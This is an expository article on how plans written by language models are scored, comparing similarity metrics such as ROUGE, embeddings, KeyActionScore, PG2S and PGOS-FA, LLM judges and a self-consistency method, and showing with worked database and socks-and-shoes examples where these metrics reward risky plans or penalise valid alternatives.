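# Evaluating task plans written by language models when many different plans can be right

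## Why many plans can be right, and how two plans are compared

A task plan is a list of steps, in natural language or code, intended to reach a stated goal. People write task plans as recipes, repair manuals, project schedules and maintenance checklists. Large language models now write them too, some for people to follow and some for software to carry out directly. Plans are harder to mark than sums because many different plans would reach a goal such as "move the company's database to a new server", so a marker can't rely on a key with a single answer. A plan that differs from the marker's own but would still reach the goal within the constraints is a valid alternative.

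The formal definition of a plan allows many plans to be right. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning problem by its possible states, the available actions, a transition function T that gives the state following each action in each state, an initial state, and a set of goal states. A plan is any sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state under T, and the definition does not limit how many such sequences there can be. For plans in everyday language, nobody has written down the states or T, so evaluators cannot use T to check whether a plan reaches a goal state and rely on substitutes for that test.

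A workflow is a task plan with explicit dependencies, usually represented as a graph with an arrow from each step to the steps that need its result. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any executable organisation of steps such as model calls, searches and code runs. It defines a workflow's structure as which components are present, how they depend on one another and how information flows between them. A numbered list doesn't show which steps depend on which, because it puts every pair of steps in order, including pairs whose order makes no difference.

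### Where valid alternatives come from

Of the reasons many plans can be right, researchers have studied free order most precisely. *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (Bäckström, 2011) uses the example of a small factory that assembles toy cars. The factory can move the wheels to their workstation and pressurise the air container in either order, but it must do both before inflating the tyres. A partial-order plan records only the orderings that matter, and it is valid only if every full ordering compatible with it is valid. One partial-order plan can therefore represent a very large number of step-by-step plans. Ten independent steps, for example, can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

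In *Some Orders Are Important*, Katz, Lee and colleagues (2024) let a user name the actions whose relative order matters, and treat two plans as the same if they contain the same actions and keep the named ones in the same order. On one task in their benchmark, this reduced about 4 million lowest-cost plans to 8. They also give a reason not to ignore order entirely, which is that a formal model may omit a real-world precondition and so make two orders look interchangeable when they are not.

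Plans also differ in granularity, the size of what counts as one step. In hierarchical planning, as *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) describes it, the planner splits each task into simpler subtasks, and splits those again, until only directly executable actions remain. A written plan has no fixed level at which the splitting must stop. "Back up the database" is one step for an administrator and perhaps six for a beginner, and a plan at either level can be correct.

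The remaining reason that several plans can be right is that they can use different methods. In hierarchical planning, a method is a rule for breaking a task into subtasks, and one task can have several methods. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) gives the example of a robot picking up a ball, where the subtasks depend on whether the ball is close. Alternatives that use a different method are the hardest to recognise by comparing plans, because the steps themselves change and the two plans may have few in common.

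### Alike, workable or better

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to move a database to a new server. Plan A is its reference plan, the one plan accepted as good, and other plans are compared against it.

- Plan A: back up, copy to the new server, check the copy, switch users over.
- Plan B: set up continuous replication, compare the servers, switch users over, keep the old server as a fallback.
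- Plan C: back up, copy to the new server, switch users over, check the copy.

Plan B shares only one step with plan A, but it is sound. Replication sends every change on the old server to the new one as it happens, someone compares the two before any user depends on the new one, and the old one stays available. Plan C has all four of plan A's steps, but it is risky because the last two are swapped. If the copy is damaged, users will already be working on it when the check fails, and the backup will not contain what they have written since the switch.

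A person can judge how alike two plans are by comparing them, without knowing anything about their subject, such as databases. Judging whether a plan would work also requires considering its goal and the world. When several plans would work, which one is better depends on what somebody wants from them.

Bäckström's toy car example shows that valid plans can differ in quality. Three plans contain the same nine actions and all produce a car, but they take different amounts of time. The original plan does the actions one at a time and takes 29 time units. Removing unnecessary ordering constraints, so that some actions can run in parallel, reduces this to 25. Mounting the top before the wheels reduces it to 16.

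Sometimes no single plan is best for everyone. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) scores plans by w × time + (1 − w) × cost, where w is how much the user cares about time and a lower score is better. Among its seven example plans, one takes 4 units of time and costs 25, another takes 7 and costs 15, and a third takes 12 and costs 5. The cheapest of these three wins when w is 0.5, the middle one when w is 0.7, and the fastest when w is 0.8. Two of the seven plans can be ruled out at any weight because another plan is both faster and cheaper, but the choice among the rest depends on the user's preference.

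Evaluations of language models do not always separate these questions. Yue and colleagues urge researchers to report workflow quality separately from task success, because a plausible graph can run badly and a poor one can succeed by using a lot of computation. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reports separate scores for how closely a revised plan's graph matches a reference, how closely its step descriptions match, what share of the other steps the revision left unchanged, and how accurate the answer was after execution. It reports accuracy only for the mathematics problems in its test set. Similarity can be measured for any pair of plans, which largely explains why evaluations so often use it in place of answers to the other two questions.

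### Counting shared steps and words

The simplest comparison counts matching steps. Precision is the share of the candidate plan's steps that match a step in the reference plan. Recall is the share of the reference plan's steps that the candidate matches. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. Suppose plan A is the reference and the candidate is plan A without "check the copy". All three remaining steps match, so precision is 1, but plan A has four steps, so recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.86. Plan B, which uses a different but sound method, matches one step in four and gets 0.25 on all three measures, far below the plan with its only safeguard deleted.

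The same counting works on dependencies. *TaskBench* (2023), a benchmark in which models arrange software tools into a plan, computes one F1 score for the tools chosen and another for the links between them. Across all models, the link scores were about 20% lower than the tool scores, a weakness that would not have been visible from the tool scores alone.

Word-overlap scores apply the idea to words instead of steps. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is based on precision. It calculates the share of the candidate's single words that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares with a geometric mean. It then lowers the result if the candidate is shorter than the reference. ROUGE, which comes from the evaluation of summaries, began as a family of recall measures. ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighbouring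 words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

Plan A as worded above has 13 words, and plan B contains 7 of them, for a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.54. This score is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because the seven matches include "the" twice and the "up" in "back up", which matches the "up" in "set up". "Check the copy" and "compare the servers" do the same job but share only the word "the".

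### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Embeddings are an attempt to compare texts by their content rather than their wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with related content get nearby lists. Cosine similarity treats two lists as arrows from the origin and measures the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Replacing (3, 4) with (6, 8) gives 0.96 again, because only the arrows' directions matter. The similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and it is 1 when the arrows point the same way.

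A high cosine similarity means that the embedding model places two texts close together. It does not measure whether following the steps would achieve the goal. How far embeddings reflect wording rather than correctness has to be tested, and students' physics answers provide one test.

BERTScore compares texts word by word, as word overlap does, but uses embeddings to measure how similar the words are. It gives each word or word fragment an embedding computed in the context of its sentence, then pairs it with the most similar one in the other text. The average similarity over the candidate's words is the precision, the average over the reference's words is the recall, and the two combine into an F1 as before. Raw scores tend to fall near the top of the scale, so researchers often rescale them against the score of unrelated sentences.

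One way to compare two plans with embeddings is to embed each plan as a single text and compute the cosine similarity between them. This takes little compute and avoids having to decide where steps begin and end. But two plans about servers, copies and users are likely to score high just because they share a topic, and changing one step may barely affect the score because the step is a small part of a long text. A single score also doesn't show where the plans differ.

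The other option is step matching. The evaluator embeds each step, computes the cosine similarity between every step in one plan and every step in the other, matches the steps into pairs, and averages the similarities of those pairs. Suppose, with invented values, that plans A and B produce four pairs: the two "switch users over" steps at 1.00, "check the copy" with "compare the servers" at 0.80, "copy to the new server" with "set up continuous replication" at 0.70, and "back up" with "keep the old server as a fallback" at 0.50. The average is 0.75, and a reader can trace it to the individual pairs.

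Many evaluators then apply a similarity threshold, the score at or above which two steps count as the same. With a threshold of 0.85, plan B has one match and an F1 of 0.25. Its F1 rises to 0.50 at a threshold of 0.75, and to 0.75 at a threshold of 0.60. The plans and embeddings are the same in all three cases, so a reported F1 of this kind means little without its threshold.

Differences in granularity also cause problems for matching. If another plan splits "back up" into three steps and each step can have only one match, two of the three go unmatched and precision drops. If several steps can share a match, a plan isn't penalized for repeating itself. Both rules ignore order. Every step of plan A has an identical step in plan C, so the average similarity of the matched pairs is exactly 1, regardless of order.

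### Scoring the order of steps

Kendall's tau measures only the order of the steps that two plans share. It is the number of pairs of shared steps that come in the same order in both plans, minus the number that come in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for fully reversed orders to 1 for identical orders. Plans A and C share four steps, which make six pairs. Plan C reverses one of those pairs, so its tau against plan A is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Plan B shares only one step with plan A, which makes no pairs, so tau is undefined.

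Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other, so it combines differences in content and order into one number. Turning C into A takes two edits. Dividing this by the four steps and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.50.

| Score against plan A | Plan B (sound) | Plan C (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 over steps, exact wording | 0.25 | 1.00 |
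| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Edit distance, as a similarity | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Kendall's tau | undefined | 0.67 |

The risky plan scores higher on every measure where both plans have a score. Adding an order measure does lower C's scores, but the drop is unrelated to the danger, since swapping two steps whose order doesn't matter would lower tau by exactly as much.

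In *StepBench*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the steps of 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, and asked models to restore the order. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, reproduced the published order for 63.0% of procedures, but for only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Its average edit-distance similarity on these long procedures was still 76.6 out of 100, so many of its failures were close to the published order. The paper acknowledges that a different order is not necessarily invalid, but an exact-match score cannot distinguish a wrong order from a different one that also works.

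Even so, reordering accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the share of full plans that an automatic judge passed, over 14 model configurations. A measure that is unfair to individual plans can apparently still rank models. I would be wary of relying on that correlation, though, because several of the configurations are larger and smaller versions of one model family, all five of the benchmark's tasks correlate at 0.85 or more, and general ability would produce the same pattern.

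### Actions, states and causal links

Researchers in diverse planning want a planner to return several plans that really differ, for instance so that a backup is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the original. To do this, they need a measure of the distance between plans. Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues (2007), in *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans*, proposed three bases for this measure: the actions in the plans, the states the world passes through, and the causal links, each of which records that one action produces a fact that another action needs.

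For actions, Nguyen and colleagues define the distance as 1 − |A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′|, which is one minus the number of actions in both plans divided by the number in at least one. Plans A and C are at distance 0. Plans A and B share one action out of seven, so their distance is 0.86. The distance for causal links uses the same formula, with links in place of actions. For states, the distance is the average of moment-by-moment comparisons between the two plans.

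Two plans can be identical when compared by their actions but different when compared by the states they pass through. Srivastava and colleagues give three plans for one goal. The first does three actions in parallel, the second does the same three in sequence, and the third goes through the same sequence of states as the second but uses partly different actions. The first two are identical when compared as sets of actions, and comparing causal links groups the plans the same way. When the plans are compared by states, the second and third are identical and the first is different.

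*Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example. It compares two delivery plans that most people would call the same, because they differ only in which of two trucks does the driving. Their similarity is 0.25 when measured by actions, 0.79 by states, and 1 by the order and timing in which they achieve their subgoals.

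The bases also differ in what they require. Actions can be read directly from the plan, but states need a simulator and causal links need a theory of the domain. In the database example, each state can be described by whether the backup has been made, the copy made, the copy checked, and the users moved. Plans A and C then differ only in the state after the third step, and their average state distance is 0.125. They also end in the same state, so comparing final states would not separate them. *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs* (2025) uses that comparison as one of its measures of model plans against human ones.

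Causal links help only if someone has recorded in the model that switching users over requires a checked copy. Otherwise, plans A and C have the same links. Once the requirement is recorded, plan C is invalid, so there is no need to measure a distance.

In behaviour planning, a more recent approach, the user names the features that matter, and two plans count as different only if they differ on at least one of them. *From Stories to Cities to Games* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2026) tries this out on three applications. For plots set in the world of Aladdin, the feature was who marries whom at the end. For the database, it could be whether anyone verifies the data before users depend on it, which would group A and B together and separate them from C. An administrator would want that grouping, but choosing the feature takes an administrator's knowledge.

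### Grading with and without a reference

Reference-based grading scores a candidate by its relation to a reference plan, as all the scores in the table do. It is repeatable and needs no expert once the reference exists, but any gap or error in the reference can affect the score. Using several references can help. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) takes five lowest-cost plans for each problem and compares the model's plan with the one closest in structure. This works when a planning program can generate the alternatives, but it usually cannot for a task such as moving a company's database. References can also be wrong. When Rahmani and colleagues had three people check each of 200 of their cleaned-up wikiHow procedures, 81.5% were judged correct by at least two of the three.

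Reference-free grading checks whether a plan meets the goal and the constraints, without comparing it to a reference plan. The grader may be a person with a list of criteria, a program that inspects the state of the world after execution, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. Cao and colleagues note that benchmarks adopted checks on the resulting state because there is more than one way to reach a goal. This kind of grading doesn't penalize a valid plan for taking a different approach, but the grader has to know, or be able to find out, what the steps would do.

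An LLM judge can also use a reference plan. The judge in *StepBench* receives the goal, the reference steps and the candidate plan, and looks for a critical failure, an error serious enough to prevent completion or make the instructions unusable. It failed one model's plan for turning all-purpose flour into cake flour because the plan left out the cornstarch, although the measuring and repeated sifting were much like the reference. It passed a plan for checking how long a Linux computer has been running, even though the plan omitted an option from the reference command, because the command still gives the answer without it.

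The judge is told to accept differences in wording, granularity, emphasis and order, along with harmless additions, as long as the necessary actions remain. The instructions don't list a different method as an acceptable difference. A judge that follows them literally could count plan B's missing backup as an omitted essential step, while plan C keeps every action and changes only the order. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts depend on the quality of the reference and on how one interprets acceptable variation.

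The usual way to test a judge is to compare its verdicts with those of people, but raw agreement can make the judge look better than it is. Suppose two raters each pass 90 plans out of 100 and agree on 90 of them. Raters who passed nine in ten at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. Here that is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each rater had passed half the plans, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Related statistics, such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, handle more than two raters.

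The correction for chance agreement is mild for the *StepBench* judge. With GPT-5 as the judge, it agreed with the majority of three people on 85.5% of 200 plans. The separate agreement rates for failed and passed plans imply that the people failed almost exactly half, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is about 0.71. The smaller, cheaper model that produced the benchmark's published scores agreed with the people on 82.5%, for a kappa of about 0.65. However, kappa measures only whether graders agree, so it would not reveal an error that the model and the people all made, such as overlooking the late check in plan C.

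## Household robot plans scored by sentence similarity

Household robots were an early test case for plans written by language models. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) gave models the name of a chore, such as "make breakfast", and one worked example of a different chore, then asked for the steps. They scored the plans on whether they would run and whether they would complete the chore.

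A plan was executable if a household simulator could parse every step and no step broke a precondition, such as the fridge being open before the robot takes milk from it. Huang and colleagues knew of no way to compute correctness for such open-ended tasks, so they had ten people answer yes or no to whether the steps would complete each task. A plan can be executable but incorrect, like a program that makes the robot wander around the house without achieving anything, or correct but not executable, like clear instructions from a person that the simulator can't parse.

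| Plans for 88 chores | Executable | Overlap with human-written program | Correct, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B | 39.4% | 7.8% | 29.3% |
| GPT-3 175B | 7.8% | 17.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3 175B, translated | 73.1% | 24.1% | 66.1% |
| GPT-3 13B, trained on human programs | 66.1% | 34.1% | 64.9% |
| Human-written | 100% | – | 70.1% |

The overlap column shows the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS) divided by the length of the longer of the two programs. The LCS is the longest shared series that ROUGE-L uses, but counted in steps instead of words. For the translated plans, Huang and colleagues replaced each of GPT-3's steps with the closest of the 47,522 steps that the simulator permits, measured by cosine similarity between sentence embeddings.

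Translation raised the overlap from 17.8% to 24.1%, but the share of verdicts that a plan was correct fell from 77.9% to 66.1%. Anyone looking only at overlap would have concluded that the plans had improved. Translated plans use the same syntax as the human programs, so more of their steps match. But no single permitted step can express "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", and some plans stopped early because the simulator lacked an action they needed.

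Huang and colleagues used LCS only as a proxy where human rating was impractical. They warned that most tasks had just one human-written program. Where there were several, any two had an LCS of at most 0.489. The evidence for the proxy comes from *VirtualHome* (2018), which introduced the simulator. There, five people rated the animated result of each of 40 programs, and their ratings broadly agreed with LCS. However, all 40 programs had an LCS of at least 0.5, and no model in the table averages above 0.35.

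Current models still write plans that run but don't reach the goal. In mid-2026, 97% of GPT 6 Sol's plans for the formal satellite planning problems in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* were executable, but only 39% were valid. *OntoPlan* (2026) also reports separately whether a robot plan runs to the end, whether it reaches the goal, and whether it does both while meeting every other constraint.

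### KeyActionScore

One argument for scoring the text alone is that execution tests more than the plan. *HELP* (2025), a household planner, deliberately leaves out success rates because the simulator's physics or the robot's control can make a perfect plan fail. Such failures were common in *PAIR* (2026), where a learned robot controller given correct plans completed, on average, less than a quarter of the subtasks before the first one it missed.

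*On Grounded Planning for Embodied Tasks with Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced KeyActionScore (KAS), a text-only score for ALFRED. ALFRED is a benchmark of household tasks in simulated rooms, with step-by-step instructions for each task. KAS compares each step of the candidate plan with the step at the same position in the reference plan. It extracts the key action phrases from both steps and computes the share of the candidate's phrases that also occur in the reference step. The plan's score is the average of these shares. Hand-written rules let "turn to the left" match "turn left", and "on the table" gets partial credit against "on the coffee table".

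Lin and colleagues fixed the order deliberately, because a score over the whole text would give credit to a useless plan that opens with the reference plan's last step. They also rejected embedding scores such as BERTScore, because "left" and "right" have similar embeddings even though a robot that confuses them ends up in the wrong place. Some robotics researchers still use BERTScore for plans. *X-Planner* (2026) does, with a warning not to read the score as a task-success rate.

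Lin and colleagues could not check whether plans with a higher KAS succeed more often. They tried giving step-by-step instructions to an existing ALFRED agent but saw no obvious difference in its results, even with the reference instructions.

Brienza, Argenziano and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent Planning using Visual Language Models*, identified two faults in KAS. It scores plans as if the reference plan were right, but some of ALFRED's reference plans are wrong. For example, the plan for putting hot bread in the refrigerator includes the step "put the knife in the microwave". KAS also credits an action only if it comes at the same point as in the reference plan, so a plan scores lower if it does independent steps in a different order.

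The proposed replacement, the Planning Goal Semantic Score (PG2S), fixes only the problem with order. It still measures similarity to a reference plan, so a sensible plan for the hot bread would lose marks for omitting the reference plan's step of putting the knife in the microwave.

### How PG2S works

PG2S averages a score for whole sentences and a score for the actions in them, each with a weight of 0.5.

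PG2S computes its sentence score by matching steps using MPNet embeddings. It takes the reference steps one at a time, pairs each with the most similar unmatched candidate step, and averages the similarities over the reference steps. Because the matching is greedy, an early reference step can take a candidate that would have been the best match for a later one.

For the action score, a grammar parser reduces each step to its main verb and any noun that is a subject or direct object. "Grab the tomato on the counter" becomes "grab" and "tomato". PG2S then uses Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word one fixed embedding, to compute the similarity of the verbs and the average similarity of the nouns, and multiplies the two. Two verbs or two nouns count as similar only if their similarity exceeds 0.708. PG2S then applies greedy matching and averaging as it does for sentences.

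The action score omits the counter in the tomato example because the word follows a preposition, as destinations usually do. Putting a tomato on the counter therefore gets the same score as putting it in the bin.

The threshold comes from work on search engines. In *Uncertainty in Neural Network Word Embedding*, Rekabsaz, Lupu and Hanbury (2016) asked how similar two words must be before a search for one should also look for the other. They counted an average of 1.6 synonyms per term in WordNet, a lexical database of English, and chose the threshold at which a word has, on average, 1.6 others at least that similar to it. For Word2Vec embeddings with 300 numbers per word, this threshold is 0.708. It worked about as well for document search as the best threshold they tried, but they did not test whether replacing one word with another would make a set of instructions wrong.

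Brienza and colleagues' pseudocode adds 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, but their text averages the similarity values. A pair of sentences with a similarity of 0.70 would contribute 1 under the pseudocode and 0.70 under the text. Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei inspected the released code and report in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark* (2026) that it scores each pair as 0 or 1, with thresholds of 0.708 for actions and 0.675 for sentences.

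The published scores fit that account. Three of them are exactly 0.000, which an average of raw similarities would almost never be, and others match simple fractions, such as 0.875 (7/8) and 0.417 (5/12). The sentence threshold of 0.675 is odd, though, because Rekabsaz and colleagues give that value for single words in 400-dimensional embeddings, and PG2S applies it to whole sentences embedded by a different model.

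### Socks and shoes

Brienza and colleagues illustrate harmless reordering with a plan for putting on shoes. The reference plan goes left sock, right sock, left shoe, right shoe. The candidate goes right sock, right shoe, left sock, left shoe, which works just as well. The candidate scores 0.33 on KAS and 0.83 on PG2S.

Counting each match as 0 or 1 can reproduce the 0.83. If all four sentences have a match, the sentence score is 1. The reference plan's last step, "Slip into the right shoe comfortably", has no direct object, so the parser may discard it and leave three actions. Both sock actions match, but the similarity between "put on" a shoe and "wear" a shoe may fall below the threshold, which would make the action score 2/3. The average of the two scores is then 0.83. If this reconstruction is right, the candidate plan lost marks only for its choice of verb.

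PG2S ignores order, so a plan that puts the shoes on before the socks would also get 0.83. This avoids KAS's problem of penalising some valid orders, but it also means that PG2S doesn't penalise impossible ones.

Adding a step to the candidate plan, even one that puts a knife in the microwave, also can't lower either score, because both scores average over the reference plan.

Brienza and colleagues also compare "walk to the desk" with "walk to the moon". The pair scores 0.67 under KAS and 0 under PG2S. But both nouns follow a preposition, so the extraction rule would discard them and leave two identical verbs. An action score of 0 makes sense if actions without a noun never count, but then "walk to the desk" would not match itself either.

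### Swapping the tomato for a bottle

To test PG2S, Brienza and colleagues corrupted six plans by replacing the names of objects or places, and checked whether the scores fell. Their main example is a plan to cool a tomato in the refrigerator and put it by the toaster. Changing "kitchen" to "bathroom" and "tomato" to "bottle" lowers the plan's PG2S score from 50% to 25% and its KAS score from 30% to 26%. Their results for all six plans include the same swap with the same KAS scores, but there PG2S falls from 41.7% to 16.7%, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

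| Words exchanged | PG2S, intact | PG2S, corrupted | KAS, intact | KAS, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| laptop/bread, pen/knife | 0.458 | 0.138 | 0.211 | 0.148 |
| kitchen/bathroom, tomato/bottle | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.302 | 0.260 |
| monitor/statue, fire/lamp | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.311 | 0.208 |
| desk/moon, card/mouse | 0.875 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| pizza/coffee | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.055 |
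| card/pencil, desk/restaurant | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.102 | 0.036 |

PG2S falls in every case, and by more than KAS. But this is an easy test, because a plan about a bottle is obviously different from one about a tomato, and a simple count of shared words would fall too. Harder tests would change "left" to "right", delete the step that opens the refrigerator, or damage the plan by graded amounts. Reversing all the steps would leave PG2S unchanged.

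The intact scores are more of a problem, because the tomato plan gets only about half the maximum score even though Brienza and colleagues read the generated plans and judged their sequences of actions correct. One reason is that the two plans divide the task differently. A single step in the reference plan covers putting the tomato in the refrigerator, closing it, waiting, opening it, taking the tomato out and closing it again. The candidate spreads these actions over seven steps, and only one of the seven can be matched to the reference step.

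The intact pizza plan and the corrupted tomato plan both have a PG2S score of 0.167, so no pass mark could separate the intact plans from the corrupted ones, even in this set of six.

### Thirty tasks in ten rooms

Brienza and colleagues then used both scores to compare four ways of producing plans for thirty tasks in ten simulated rooms. The input was either an image of the room or a table of its objects, and the plan came from either one agent or three. In the three-agent version, one agent listed objects and their relations, one described the scene and one wrote the plan. The paper concludes that three agents with an image did best.

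Average PG2S scores were higher with an image than with a table, but no higher with three agents than with one. With a table, the average was 0.25 for one agent and 0.21 for three. With an image, it was 0.40 for both, and three agents scored higher than one on 13 tasks, lower on 8 and the same on 9.

KAS returned no score for 61 of the 120 plans, probably because of a problem in the implementation and not in the measure. Brienza and colleagues say that KAS cannot compare plans of different lengths, but Lin and colleagues' definition handles them by cutting off surplus steps or repeating the last step of a short plan. KAS also scored the tomato plan, which has twelve steps, while the reference plan has six.

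Brienza and colleagues argue for a text-only score because a robot should not have to risk damage to find out that its plan is bad. PG2S could serve that purpose only if low scores predicted failure, and the paper reports no correlation between the scores and either execution results or human ratings. An average of 0.40 could come from thirty good plans in unfamiliar wording, or from a mixture of good and bad ones.

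### Adding order and a penalty for extra steps

Pourasghari and colleagues revised PG2S in October 2026 for instructions in Persian. Their dataset has 258 instructions about 230 photographs of real homes and offices. Each instruction has either a reference plan or a label marking it as impossible in that scene. The revised score, PGOS-FA, is 1 if an instruction is marked impossible in both the dataset and the model's output, and 0 if it is marked impossible in only one of them.

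For all other instructions, PGOS-FA keeps the two parts of PG2S but uses the similarity values themselves instead of 0 or 1. It divides their total by the number of steps in the longer plan to get a content term, so extra steps now lower the score. It also adds an order term, Kendall's tau over the matched steps, rescaled from 0 to 1. Each part is 0.7 × content + 0.3 × order.

The socks and shoes show how much this helps. Assume that every step matches perfectly, so that content is 1 and only order varies.

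| Order of steps | Possible? | Kendall's tau | PGOS-FA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sock, right sock, left shoe, right shoe (reference) | Yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| Right sock, right shoe, left sock, left shoe | Yes | 0 | 0.85 |
| Left shoe, right shoe, left sock, right sock | No | −1/3 | 0.80 |
| Left sock, left shoe, right shoe, right sock | No | 1/3 | 0.90 |

The plan that puts both shoes on first now loses points, but it scores only 0.05 below the valid alternative. The plan in the last row is impossible, because the right shoe goes on before the right sock, yet it scores higher than the valid alternative because it reverses two pairs of steps instead of three. When only one step is matched, there are no pairs to compare and PGOS-FA sets the order term to 0, so a perfect one-step plan gets 0.7.

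Pourasghari and colleagues tested the score on 16 plans, half of them correct. The correct plans averaged 0.883 and the incorrect ones 0.595. They measured this gap with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores, and got 1.33. Without the order term, d rises to 1.52, so the term made the score slightly worse at separating correct plans from incorrect ones.

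They point out that most of the incorrect plans had the wrong content, not the wrong order, so they tested order alone by shuffling the steps of 233 reference plans. The average order term fell from 1.000 to 0.531. This confirms that the term responds to shuffling, which its formula guarantees, since random orders average about 0.5 on this scale. It doesn't show that the term picks out harmful changes, because they counted every shuffled plan as wrong, including any that would still work.

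Their study also compares the metric with human ratings, which was not done for PG2S. Three people rated 79 model-written plans from 1 to 5 without seeing the automatic scores, and PGOS-FA had a correlation of 0.68 with their average rating. The correlation for an LLM judge was 0.58, but the judge gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which can't follow a five-point scale closely. The raters were scoring how well each plan agreed with the reference plan, so the correlation is good evidence that PGOS-FA measures similarity as people see it, but provides little evidence about whether the plans would work.

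Pourasghari and colleagues found that at least one of their best system's 12 lowest-scoring plans was arguably a reasonable reading of the instruction. It scored close to zero because it used a different object from the reference plan, though that object was also plausible in the photograph.

Similarity may also explain part of their largest result. Their best system, which gives the model reference plans for similar instructions as examples along with some other aids, raised the average PGOS-FA on 99 test instructions from 0.376 to 0.524. In an earlier trial on 39 instructions, a single example accounted for most of the gain. The LLM judge passed 21.2% of the test plans without these aids and 25.3% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

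Pourasghari and colleagues conclude that the judge is too imprecise to detect the improvement. But the examples may mainly have taught the model to word and divide its steps as the reference plans do. Huang and colleagues' translated plans gained overlap in a similar way, and people judged fewer of those plans correct.

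## Successive versions of a project plan compared with each other

PG2S and similar methods need a reference plan. Without one, an evaluator can ask the model for the same plan several times and compare the answers. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) at Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment, built a planning method on this comparison. They wanted language models to give repeatable results in industrial use.

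Their task was a software project in three sprints, which are short fixed periods of work. The system had to collect sensor readings, process and store them, and give authorised users access. For each sprint, the model had to list the tasks with effort estimates, dependencies, acceptance criteria and the team responsible. The method works as follows:

1. The model, GPT-5-chat, writes a plan.
2. It writes another plan from the same prompt.
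3. It scores the similarity of the two latest plans from 0 to 1.
4. If the score is at least 0.85, the method returns the latest plan. Otherwise it goes back to step 2, up to a limit of five plans.

A run that never reaches 0.85 returns its fifth plan.

Freeman and colleagues reason that when the same prompt produces structurally different plans, at least one of them probably leaves something out. This inference is doubtful when a task has several valid plans. Plans A and B for the database share only one step, and neither leaves out anything necessary.

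They also point out that the method is circular, because the same model writes the plans and scores their agreement. They suggest replacing its scores with the cosine similarity of embeddings, but did not check whether the two measures correspond.

To test the method, they ran it 100 times on this one prompt. The same model then judged the last plan of each run against the first for accuracy, clarity and directness. It rated the last plan better in 75 runs, the same in 18 and worse in 7.

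In some of the logged runs rated "same", two plans reached a similarity score of 0.85 although their task lists differed materially. In one case, only one plan included CI/CD setup, the automated building, testing and release of software. Freeman and colleagues conclude that the score measured structure and not coverage of the requirements. The scoring prompt may be partly responsible, because its criterion is whether two texts "express the exact same ideas and conclusions" and it never mentions requirements.

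### What the 75 wins measure

According to the paper's appendix, the model writes each plan independently from the same prompt, which has no place for an earlier draft. Earlier drafts go only into the separate prompts for scoring similarity and summarising changes. So although the plans are called versions, the fifth is a fresh attempt, not a revision of the fourth, and the model isn't converging on a plan as the run goes on. If any two drafts had a 50% chance of reaching a similarity score of 0.85, roughly 94% of runs would still stop by the fifth plan.

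If the drafts were independent and the number of attempts was fixed, the last plan should beat the first about as often as it loses. The judge preferred one of the two plans in 82 of the runs, so each should have won about 41. The last plan won 75 and the first won 7. The probability of a split that uneven is far below one in a trillion, so something other than luck favoured the last plan.

The stopping rule could give the last plan a real advantage. In a run that goes past two plans, the first plan did not match the second, so it is more likely than usual to be an odd one. The last plan usually did match the one before it. If odd plans tend to be worse, the last plan will win more often than it loses.

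This advantage has a limit, however, because the last plan can beat the first only if at least one later plan is better than the first. Among five independent drafts, the first is the best one time in five, so even a rule that always chose the best draft would beat the first in only 80% of runs. With three drafts the limit is 67%, and most of the runs that Freeman and colleagues plot stop by the third draft. To get 75 wins, a rule based only on similarity would have to choose almost as well as a perfect judge of quality.

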